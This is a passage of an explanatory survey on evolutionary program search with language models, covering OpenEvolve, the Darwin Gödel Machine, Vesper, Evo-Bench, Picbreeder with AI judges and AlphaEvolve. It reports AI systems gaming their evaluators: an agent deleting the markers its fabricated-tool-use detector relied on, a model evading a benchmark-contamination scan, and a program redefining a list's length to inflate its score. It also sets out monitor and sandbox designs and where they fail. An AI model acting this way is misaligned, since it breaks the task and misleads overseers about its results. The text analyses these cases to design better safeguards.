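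Earlier in the same run, another edit outside the markers had cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. That change had no obvious benefit, so the language model seems to have occasionally edited outside the markers without being rewarded for it. Selection then favoured the one such edit that raised the score.

The markers failed because OpenEvolve applies an edit wherever it finds the matching passage, inside or outside them. According to the researchers' analysis, the default prompt did not mention the markers, although another appendix describes the prompt as a request for changes to the marked region. The evaluator in this run also did not check how many tokens a policy kept.

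One run proves that the boundary did not hold, because a working boundary would block every such edit. It can't show how often a search will cross an unenforced boundary, or whether the good policy at iteration 1,073 was luck or something that most runs would find. Poudel and colleagues make the point about luck themselves and recommend at least three runs with different random seeds for any claim of that kind.

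### The proposed repairs

They propose three changes:

- OpenEvolve should reject any edit whose target passage is outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code.
- The prompt should explain the markers and warn that the program will discard edits outside them.
- The evaluator should detect outputs that have the wrong length or keep everything.

Rejecting outside edits would have stopped the rewrite at iteration 1,264. It would not have stopped the two earlier exploits, because in those runs the search was allowed to edit the function that picked the tokens. The check on outputs would have caught all three. It can catch a fault no matter which line of code caused it, but only if somebody has thought to check for that fault.

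The sentence in the prompt is the weakest of the three repairs, since a language model may ignore it. It could still save computation by reducing the number of edits the program throws away. The researchers have drafted a new starting program with the other two repairs but do not report any runs with it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In OpenEvolve, the language model edits a program that does some other job, while the candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs can't be obtained in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

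Each candidate is a coding agent made up of a language model with fixed weights and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The archive starts with one simple agent. In each iteration the program picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, though any agent in the archive can be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.

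After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

A new agent enters the archive only if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, which the program checks with ten tasks. Agents that pass attempt 50 more tasks, and the strongest on SWE-bench attempt 200 in total. The first check is a minimal criterion, but it doesn't restrict what the agents edit.

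Other limits are outside the agents' code. Every agent runs under a strict time limit in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its access to the network and the rest of the computer. The agents also cannot modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. These limits protect the computer and the search procedure, but they don't ensure that an agent earned its score honestly.

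### The test on invented tool use

This mattered because, when a conversation became very long, the agents' language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call without calling a tool. In one example, it printed a log of six successful tests that had never run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, this log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

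Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix the fault. They scored each agent by its average over three programming tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use, and up to 2 if every call to the language model also used a real tool.

To detect fabricated tool use, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If a marker appeared in text that the language model had written, the model was imitating a tool.

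Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, without fixing the underlying fault.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, and the researchers judged that it had earned this legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the records of real tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text when no tool had run. Deleting these results partly overlaps with gaming the detector, because it removes text that the detector examines. But it also prevents the agent from relying on a false log later, which was the reason for the test.

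The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification. They found that cheating was more frequent when the code was visible, but they do not give the rates. Agent 114 appeared even though the detector's code was hidden, and it could still see the markers because its own code wrote them.

The cheat may have been accidental. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured log format, which is a routine cleanup. If agents edit their logging code often enough, one of them is likely to disturb the markers and get a perfect score from the scoring function. Hiding the detector makes a cheat harder to plan but does not prevent an agent from cheating by accident.

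A more reliable detector would record tool use outside the agents' code. The sandbox could keep this record, since every real command has to run there. The evaluator could then compare what the language model wrote with what had actually run, and an agent would gain nothing by changing its own log.

Sakana AI reports that people caught the cheat quickly because the archive stores every change in an agent's ancestry. People can use that record to find out how an agent got its score, but they have to decide to look. They have reason to check a perfect score after two modifications, as they did with the eviction policies that nearly matched an uncompressed model, but they might not check an agent whose cheat raised its score from 1.2 to 1.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

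### A second agent as reviewer: Vesper

Another agent can read every candidate, so that catching exploits doesn't depend on people becoming suspicious. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper that does this. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates that it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

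Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Circles that don't overlap have a total area of at most 1, so their 26 radii cannot add up to more than √(26/π), about 2.88. With the stronger of two language models and no reviewer, the system recorded scores above ten billion. The researchers therefore excluded every score above 3 when they reported the best valid results of the runs without a reviewer.

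The next table gives, for two runs, the share of candidates the reviewer flagged and the best valid score. In some runs, the agents could also look up the results of earlier attempts in a database.

| Model writing the candidates | Database | Flagged | Best with reviewer | Best without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
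| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but their figures don't support this. The best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower with the reviewer in the other three. Every run had a budget of 40 million tokens, and runs with a reviewer generally produced fewer candidates, for example 338 instead of 452 for the stronger model without the database. Two runs per setting are too few to measure a small effect. Several settings also reached almost the same score, so the task may have left little room for improvement.

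The reviewer did keep impossible scores out of the recorded results, but a single line of code that rejects scores above 2.88 would have done the same here at almost no cost. A reviewer is more useful when a false score falls within the possible range, like the 95.6 for the eviction policies.

The share of candidates flagged may also differ from the share that cheated, because nobody reports checking the reviewer's verdicts. In the first row of the table, the reviewer flagged an average of 92 candidates per run. If it caught 95 per cent of cheats and flagged no honest candidates, it missed about five cheats per run. Selection would favour any of these whose false scores were higher than the honest candidates' scores.

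The weaker model reviewed the candidates in every reviewed run, including its own, so its clean record there should be treated with some caution. But its runs without a reviewer also produced no impossible scores, which suggests that it did cheat less. Poudel and colleagues expected models with stronger reasoning to be more likely to respect a boundary that the software does not enforce. The circle-packing results suggest the opposite, though they come from only two models and involve a different kind of limit.

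### Keeping the evaluator out of reach: Evo-Bench

Another approach is to put the evaluator where no edit can reach it. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare how well nine language models improve an agent's harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides when it should stop. One model edits the harness, and a second, fixed model uses it to carry out tasks. The system revises a single harness instead of keeping a population, so it is only loosely evolutionary, but its evaluator needs the same protection.

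The editing model can study 160 practice tasks, including the correct answers and the logs of earlier attempts. It can write only to the harness and a scratch area. For each test, the system copies a read-only snapshot of the harness into a separate sandbox, along with a version of the task without answers. The scoring code, task definitions and iteration count stay on the host computer, outside both sandboxes. The final score comes from 448 other tasks, which the system uses only after freezing the harness.

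In this design, a harness can't remove the evaluator's markers or skip its checks unless it breaks out of the sandbox. It can still cheat through its answers, for instance by looking up the benchmark's published answers, since many of the tasks require web searches. Huang and colleagues therefore scan all output from the web and command-line tools for known benchmark material, and give a score of zero to any attempt that received it.

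A harness could evade this scan by rewording or encoding what it found, so an AI reviewer also reads the complete logs of every run. The reviewer found evasion by only one of the nine models, MiniMax M3. After the researchers scored the affected attempts as zero, M3 still ranked fifth.

They do not report how many attempts were affected or what the score was before the correction. They also ran each model only once, and never without the separation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much cheating the separation prevents. It does show that models can make large improvements under these restrictions. The best harness scored 46.3 on the final tasks, compared with 29.7 for the starting version and 47.5 for a combination of human-designed harnesses.

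The final tasks also protect against a harness that overfits the practice tasks. Small differences between models still mean little. One model submitted the same harness three times during its run, and its practice scores varied by 2.2 points.

### The debate on control and creativity

All these repairs assume that designers know what they want to measure. Some researchers want searches with no fixed goal, which keep producing new things as biological evolution does. Researchers debate whether anyone can control such open-ended search without losing the creativity that makes it worthwhile.

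Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that the main difficulty is that the designer has only indirect control. The designer of an open-ended search sets general incentives, such as surviving or being different, and hopes that something they want will emerge, whereas in an ordinary search they score the thing they want directly. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents develop drives of their own, which may match neither the incentives nor the designer's hopes. For example, evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans who use contraception.

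They don't think such a mismatch is purely bad. Much of what people value, including art, justice and intellectual life, would disappear if everyone tried only to have as many descendants as possible. A method that tied agents strictly to the incentives of the search could therefore prevent some of the best outcomes as well as the worst.

Ecoffet and colleagues find evidence on both sides of whether control is possible. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to solve one ecological problem caused serious damage and didn't solve it. The researchers make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. One would copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random seeds and measure how far the results diverge. Another would use novelty search to find as many robot behaviours as possible without ever testing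 one that crashes into a wall.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. They use a definition with two conditions. Let Mₜ be an observer's model of the system at time t, and let L(Mₜ, Aₛ) be the error when this model predicts Aₛ, the product that appears at time s. The system is novel if, for every t and every later time s, there is a still later time u with

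E[L(Mₜ, Aₛ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)]

where E is the expected value. An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet later products that are harder to predict. The system is learnable if an observer who has watched it for longer predicts later products better, so that for all t < s < u

E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)] > E[L(Mₛ, Aᵤ)]

Sheth and colleagues think a single safety test is not enough because, under the first condition, products that pass today may be a poor guide to later ones. The second condition gives some hope, since an overseer who keeps watching will get better at predicting what comes next. They therefore recommend continuous oversight that adapts with the system, and also suggest limits on how much each product may differ from the last.

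However, an unpredictable product is not necessarily harmful, and a limit can hold for every product even if nobody can predict any of them. For example, GENOCOP's random operators produce unpredictable candidates, but all of them stay within a convex feasible region. The argument is much stronger for harms that nobody can define in advance, because nobody can build a boundary against them.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They do not prove or measure this. Their main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry of its add-on skills. OpenClaw is a good example of growth outpacing security, but it doesn't show that the two must conflict.

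Defenders of open-ended search acknowledge many of its risks. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) says that such systems could exploit badly specified goals or create dangerous knowledge, and that the danger grows when they act directly on the world. It treats open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and expresses hope that existing methods for safe exploration will carry over. Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe.

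Filters like the one in safe CMA-ES rely on small changes having small effects, but a small change to a program can have a large effect. Deleting five characters from one eviction policy raised the share of tokens it kept from 12 to 100 per cent. A filter for programs would therefore have to compare what they do instead of how their code looks. That usually requires running them, so the filter is useful only if the sandbox is already secure.

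Some critics think limits on open-ended systems will either fail or be so strict that they destroy the benefits. Others expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour without outside control, or point out that open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding weaknesses in it. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled experiments may not last elsewhere, and that useful applications do not remove the need to study the risks. They say they want to examine the risks before people deploy such systems, not to restrict development broadly.

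How much a limit reduces creativity depends on what it restricts. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without the archive, in which every change had to build on the latest working agent. It did worse on both benchmarks, partly because one poor modification held back the changes that followed. The strictest criterion in Chromaria also left evolution very little to explore. Protecting the evaluator, however, leaves the search free to try any honest solution. Enforcing the token budget excluded only policies that had not done the task, and the models in Evo-Bench improved their harnesses considerably without access to the scoring code.

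## Human selection: Picbreeder and its repetition with AI judges

Most of the evaluators described so far could catch only faults that somebody had thought to check for. In interactive evolution, a person chooses the parents and can also notice faults that nobody anticipated. The method, which Takagi surveys in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2002), suits judgments that people make easily but nobody can turn into a formula, such as whether a picture is attractive.

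### From biomorphs to Picbreeder

The idea comes from Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, which described a small program called Biomorphs. The program showed variations on a simple figure, the user picked one, and the program bred the next set from it. Karl Sims, who later evolved the simulated swimming creatures, applied the method to computer graphics in 1991. For a museum exhibit in 1993, he put pictures on several displays, and visitors chose the parents by standing in front of the pictures they liked. Other people have since bred jazz solos, three-dimensional models and police sketches of suspects.

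When many people breed a single population, their tastes can cancel out. The Living Image Project, a website that ran from 2006 to 2007, needed 300 votes for each new generation. It produced only 25 generations in 14 months, and users who wanted different things had no way to coordinate.

Kenneth Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida avoided this problem in Picbreeder, a website where each user bred pictures separately but could start from anyone else's. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes the site and its first three years.

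### How a small network draws a picture

In Picbreeder, the genotype is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that the program runs once for every pixel to compute its colour. The network's inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and its distance from the centre of the picture. Its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness.

Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function to the total. The function can be a sine, a cosine, a bell curve, an S-shaped curve or the identity, which leaves the total unchanged. Sines and cosines create repetition, and a bell curve creates symmetry because it gives the same value for a number and its negative.

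Suppose node A computes e^(−x²), and node B computes sin(10A + 3y) and sets the brightness. A has the same value at x and −x (0.78 at both 0.5 and −0.5, for example), so the left and right halves of the picture match. If a mutation changes the 10 to 11, both halves change in the same way. If another mutation connects x directly to B with a small weight, the halves become slightly different, as they are in most faces.

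An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves these networks. It starts with very small networks, which in Picbreeder had one hidden node and five connections. Mutations change the weights and occasionally add a node or a connection, so the search space starts small and gains dimensions as the networks grow. By 2010, the networks behind published pictures had an average of about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

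The encoding does not produce recognisable pictures by itself. Secretan and colleagues generated networks by making every selection at random, for about as many generations as users typically took. The resulting images had more structure than random pixels but didn't look like anything familiar.

### Breeding, publishing and branching

A Picbreeder user sees 15 pictures, selects one or more as parents and presses a button to get the next 15. A slider controls the strength of mutation. Users can publish results they like, and anyone can then branch a published picture by breeding from a copy of its network, which leaves the original unchanged on the site. Users also rate pictures, and the front page shows popular ones along with eight random ones, so that less popular pictures have a chance to evolve further.

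Between August 2007 and August 2010, the site had over 85,000 visits and gained more than 500 registered users. People made over 155,000 selections and published over 7,500 pictures, including 827 by the researchers. About 88 per cent of the pictures were branches of earlier ones.

On average, a published picture took 20 generations in its final session (the median was 11) but had 151 generations of ancestry, spread over nearly ten earlier published pictures. Only 2 per cent of the 763 top-rated pictures had evolved within 20 generations in total. Branching therefore allowed much longer searches than one person would normally complete.

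It also let users evolve a picture into something its creator had not intended. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of slides from the site's seventh year, Stanley describes how an attempt to breed more alien faces from another user's alien produced a car. The alien's eyes moved down and became wheels. By its seventh year, the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users.

These figures overstate the breadth of the community, because the archive largely reflects the tastes of a few enthusiasts. One user had published more than 2,500 pictures by 2010, and the ten most active users had published over half of the top-rated ones.

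A picture's total number of generations was barely correlated with its average rating (0.09). Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture, which Secretan and colleagues take as a reason to promote promising designs. But users also branched top-rated pictures about four times as often, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

### How much selection a person can apply

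Interactive evolution usually lasts 10 to 20 generations before the user gets tired or bored. In 20 generations of 15 pictures, a user sees at most 300 candidates, while an automatic search can test millions.

A user sees few pictures in a session, which limits what they can achieve but also protects them from rare flaws in their own judgement. If a user would wrongly accept one picture in 10,000, they have about a 3 per cent chance of meeting such a picture in a session. An automatic search through 4.5 million candidates would produce 450 of them on average. The protection is weaker for a whole community, whose members together see many more pictures. Picbreeder's users had looked at about 2.3 million by 2010, if every selection came from a full screen of 15.

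Paid workers can do the selecting in place of enthusiastic volunteers. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate pictures made by CPPNs. Each generation had nine pictures, and five workers each earned 5 cents for rating them, so a run of ten generations cost $2.50. Independent raters preferred the final pictures to the first ones when the search had started from pictures that a program had already evolved to be complex and unusual. Judging 4.5 million pictures at that rate would cost $125,000.

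In preliminary experiments, Lehman and Miikkulainen found that averaging the workers' ratings favoured mediocre pictures. Suppose there are only two pictures, and the five workers rate the first 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 and all give the second a 3. The first averages 2.6 and the second 3, so the bland second picture wins. They instead gave each picture offspring in proportion to the number of workers who rated it highest, so the first picture would get two fifths of the offspring.

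That rule is good for finding interesting pictures but bad for enforcing a limit. If a rating of 1 meant "unacceptable", a picture that most workers rated 1 would still become a parent.

### Evolving the same pictures again

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether an automatic search could find pictures that Picbreeder's users had found. They used six pictures from the site, each as the target of a new search with the same networks and NEAT software. A program replaced the user and scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target.

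The program compared the brightness of each of 128 × 128 pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a feature with value c in the candidate and t in the target, the mismatch was 1 − e^(−5|c − t|). With err as the average mismatch, the fitness was

f = 1 − err²

A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75, which means an average mismatch below 0.5. Each target had 20 runs, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations. The next table compares the results with the original pictures.

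| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections, original and re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 and 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 and – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 and – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 and – |

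The scoring formula did work when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only the five weights to evolve. In that setup, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

They blame the use of a target. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users kept them because they were appealing in their own right. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull would discard all three. A more accurate measure of resemblance would penalise these useful ancestors even more heavily. This is the problem of deception that led to novelty search.

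The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is less fair to the automatic search than it looks. Picbreeder's users never had to produce a particular skull, because the targets were chosen afterwards from the thousands of pictures they had made. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that a person who tries to breed the skull again from scratch will almost certainly fail too. A fairer comparison would count how often each method produces any recognisable picture, and they suggest judging evolutionary algorithms in roughly this way.

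Woolley and Stanley also argue that matching a target piece by piece makes networks needlessly large. The networks that matched the two simplest targets had about four times as many connections as the originals. However, in the runs they illustrate, the best networks have roughly 20 functions whatever the target. This includes the networks that failed to match the skull, whose original network had 23 functions. So the extra size may partly come from the search's settings or from running it for so long.

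### Two networks that draw the same skull

A different training method can reproduce the skull when the skull is its target. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. This method repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The researchers rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computes, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look identical, although training failed on the original, irregular structure. A fixed target therefore doesn't always prevent success, contrary to what Stanley, a co-author of both papers, had suggested in the slides.

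The networks work very differently inside. Each node in a CPPN computes a value for every pixel, so its output can be drawn as a picture. In the network that people bred, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the nodes show a disorderly patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

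Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the human-bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder pictures. They chose the illustrated examples to show both networks at their best, but also published the full set.

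They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical first and face-like later, so the skull inherited both features. The trained network had no such ancestors and built the two sides separately.

We can't tell from the experiment how much of this was due to human choice, because the two methods also differ in whether the network grows and whether it has a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues say they don't fully understand which factors matter.

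Someone who selects by looking at pictures will judge the two skulls equally good, although one would have far more useful offspring. People can still influence the internal structure indirectly. If a network's mutants mostly look broken, the user will find little to choose among the next 15 pictures and may go back and breed from something else. This works only on internal features that soon affect what the user sees.

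### Replacing the users with a language model

Replacing human judges with models that can interpret images avoids the problem of boredom. *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026) uses such models to judge evolved designs, either by predicting an aesthetic score for each or by comparing them with one another. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of every user.

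A session works like this:

1. The model sees 100 pictures from the archive. They consist of 20 top-rated, 20 highly rated recent, 20 most-branched, 20 newest and 20 random ones.
2. It picks one to branch or starts from random networks.
3. It sees 15 candidates, selects the parents, and repeats this for 20 generations.
4. It publishes one picture and gives it a title.

Once the archive is large enough, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the pictures on a scale of 1 to 5 after every five publications. Ten sessions run at once, and each experiment has 2,000 sessions and six repetitions.

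According to *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, the agents had no target picture and no explicit definition of progress. But their prompt gave them the goal to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", an instruction Picbreeder's users did not have. The agents also had to stop at 20 generations, which not every user did. Earle and colleagues fixed the length because agents that were free to choose published almost immediately and stopped.

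The networks may also differ, since the functions that Earle and colleagues list for hidden nodes do not include the bell curve, which the original site used. Lacking it could put the agents at some disadvantage, though the effect may be small because cosines can also produce symmetry.

To measure how varied an archive is, Earle and colleagues used another model to place each picture in a space where similar pictures are close together. They picked 100 pictures as far apart as possible and found the smallest radius, which they call visual coverage, at which spheres around those 100 contain the whole archive. They also calculated the same radius for captions of the pictures, and measured recall, a score for how closely the archive depicts 1,824 common objects.

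| Who selected | Visual coverage | Caption coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Gemini, default setting | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of selections random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| Gemini, with a memory of ten steps | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
| Gemini, with 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.086 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
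| Nobody (every choice random) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |

In the default setting, the agent remembers one previous step. Its visual coverage was about the same as with no selection, although its pictures were more recognisable. The archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same few forms, such as foxes and fishbones, because the agents kept branching from the same pictures.

People also made bigger leaps than the model did. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the model reached a car through a chrome bird, a driver's seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

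The "1,000 agents" in the experiment are 1,000 short personality descriptions. The program added one of them to the prompt in each session. One has the model act like a plumber searching for leaks. With all 1,000, the agents closed about three quarters of the gap in visual coverage between the default setting and people. Using only ten personalities did not help. One of the ten, which looked for the red of terracotta clay, produced a large set of almost identical red squares.

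Producing an archive of about 10,000 pictures with agents that remembered their whole session cost roughly $10,000, or $1 per published picture. At Lehman and Miikkulainen's prices, $1 would buy 20 human choices, one for each generation in a session.

Earle and colleagues repeated the weight test on an agent-bred network that draws a skull. Changing its weights altered the skull fairly smoothly and usually left it recognisable, which was not the case in the trained network. However, no single weight controlled the mouth or an eye. This suggests that gradual growth without a fixed target explains part of the orderly structure in the human-bred network. The evidence comes from only one agent-bred network, though, and its skull is cruder than the human-bred one and differs from it.

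### Can lids and fine textures

In several runs where the agents had a memory of ten steps, they bred huge numbers of almost photographic pictures of can lids seen from above. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) show the top-rated pictures from one such run on a project website, also called *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*. Every one is a can lid with an average rating of 5.00, the maximum.

The model judged the lids reasonably, since they are familiar objects, as the prompt specified, and some are well drawn. But nobody wanted an archive full of them. The sampling also helped them spread, because 60 of the 100 pictures an agent could branch from were chosen for their ratings or their number of branches. The original front page promoted popular pictures too, but its users had more varied tastes.

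The archives with 1,000 personalities had a different problem. Between 10 and 20 per cent of their pictures were fine-grained, mostly grey textures that people could not interpret. Such pictures were rare in the other settings. The project website compares them to "fooling" images, which image classifiers confidently label as objects even though people see only patterns.

Earle and colleagues suspect that such a texture can satisfy many personalities at once. It might be accepted both by an agent looking for "the visual equivalent of a wailing siren" and by one looking for bad television reception. They propose testing this by having a model describe the same texture repeatedly and seeing how much the descriptions vary. If they are right, the agents' selection exploited a weakness in the judge, much as the sorting program exploited a weakness in its tests.

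The textures also make the coverage figures harder to trust. An unusual texture can raise coverage as much as an unusual animal can, so the score of 0.665 probably overstates how close the agents came to people. Coverage also ignores repetition. Suppose four pictures lie on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the measure uses two spheres instead of 100. The radius is 1, and adding a thousand copies of the first picture to the archive would not change it.

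Although it is newer, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall, and its runs often got stuck on mushroom-like shapes. Runs with smaller Gemini models tended towards noisy textures, and those with two small open models produced little else.

### What people can and cannot reject

Human choice limits a search when the person can see the fault and dislikes it. If an expert had been choosing the parents in Schoenauer's seismic search, they would have rejected the chaotic piles of rock in the first few generations, without needing a rule against them. Picbreeder's users likewise avoided filling the site with noise without having to define it.

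Pictures are an unusually easy case because nearly everything the network does is visible on the screen, but some differences between networks are not. Suppose the picture runs from x = −1 to x = 1 and its pixels are 1/64 apart. A network that adds sin(64πx) to the brightness draws exactly the same picture as one that doesn't, because this term is zero at every pixel. At twice the resolution, the term produces stripes that nobody could have detected by looking at the original picture.

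Most evolved programs and robots have far more hidden behaviour than this. Someone who watches a robot cross a room ten times learns little about what it will do on a staircase. Showing them more situations helps, but each one uses up some of their patience.

We can't learn from Picbreeder itself how reliably people enforce a limit, because nobody declared any kind of picture unacceptable and there were no violations to count. Its users also had little reason to push against a limit, since they weren't trying to maximise a score.

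A direct test would be to ask users to breed whatever they like but never publish a face. "Face" was among the ten most common tags on the site, so the rule would forbid something the search often finds and people often like. Independent viewers could then count the faces that were published, and researchers could run the same test with AI judges.

The result would depend on how the site combined people's decisions. On Picbreeder, a picture survives if even one person publishes it. If 500 users came across a forbidden picture and each had a 1 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that at least one would keep it would be over 99 per cent. To enforce a limit, a site would have to let any one of several reviewers veto a picture. If three reviewers each miss one violation in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same violation only once in a million.

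AI reviewers could check every candidate without tiring, but copies of one model are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Each rating session used a copy of the model with no memory of the other sessions, and the top can lids received only 5s.

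## Human experts supervising AlphaEvolve

Picbreeder's users chose the parents themselves, whereas in AlphaEvolve a language model rewrites programs and a score determines which ones survive. People write the evaluator before the run, watch the results, and stop and restart the run when something looks wrong. One run can produce tens of thousands of programs, and the evaluator applies a person's decisions, including any mistakes, to all of them.

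*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve in this way for three months. They were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some of them rarely wrote code. They chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and created over 2,300 experiments, an average of more than two per person per day.

### Setting up and watching a run

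An experiment needs a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. In the interface used for the study, an AI assistant drafts all three from the user's own description and writes code that draws a picture of each candidate's result. The user then corrects the draft by chatting with the assistant or editing it directly.

The assistant's instructions include advice from experienced users. One piece of this advice concerns the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve does better on this problem when the candidates are programs that search for a good arrangement within a time limit, instead of programs that output one directly.

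A full run may need thousands of calls to a language model over several days, so users first do a short test run in a sandbox. They look at the scores and pictures, while a "critique agent" checks the set-up for loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team has seen before. Unlike Vesper's reviewer, the critique agent works before the search begins, when flaws take little work to fix, but it has no evolved cheats to examine.

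Users judged a run by looking at the chart of the best score, the constructions (the mathematical objects that the programs produced, such as sets of points), pictures of these, and short AI-written summaries of each program's strategy. They seldom judged it by reading the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. They checked several times on the first day, and then daily or less often. If the score was rising only by amounts that chance or rounding could explain, they had a reason to stop the run. One participant's record shows a series of short runs on one problem, followed by runs lasting several days.

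### Reward hacking despite the critique

The study describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

In one case, a program created a new type of list and redefined its length. A trick like this can work without any change to the evaluator, because Python gets a list's length from code belonging to that type of list. Suppose the score is the number of points in a valid arrangement. A candidate could return 12 valid points in a list whose length is defined as 1,000. To prevent this, the evaluator can accept only plain text, build its own list from it and count the entries.

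According to the researchers, the critique agent was effective at finding common reward hacks before a run, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search. They give no figures for either claim and did not test the interface without the agent. They also acknowledge having limited evidence of how well several of their tools work.

One user reported that asking the assistant to update a single function could destroy the rest of the evaluation code. Users also had trouble telling their many similar experiments apart, so they could easily restart from an earlier version that still had a loophole they had since closed.

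These findings come mainly from interviews, messages and usage logs, and all the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so they were free to abandon a suspicious run. More importantly, they could report only the cheats they noticed, and nobody measured how many they missed. The researchers logged the evaluators and candidates from all the experiments, so they could estimate how many cheats were missed by rechecking the winners in a random sample with stricter evaluators.

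### Tuning a penalty in conversation

In one conversation in the study, a user and a member of the AlphaEvolve team adjusted a score together. The user wanted to cut every edge of a shape, apparently an n-dimensional cube, with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is a flat cut, such as a line through a square or a plane through an ordinary cube. AlphaEvolve easily found solutions with n hyperplanes, or n − 1 with a hint, but then made no progress because the score did not show whether a new idea was closer to a better solution.

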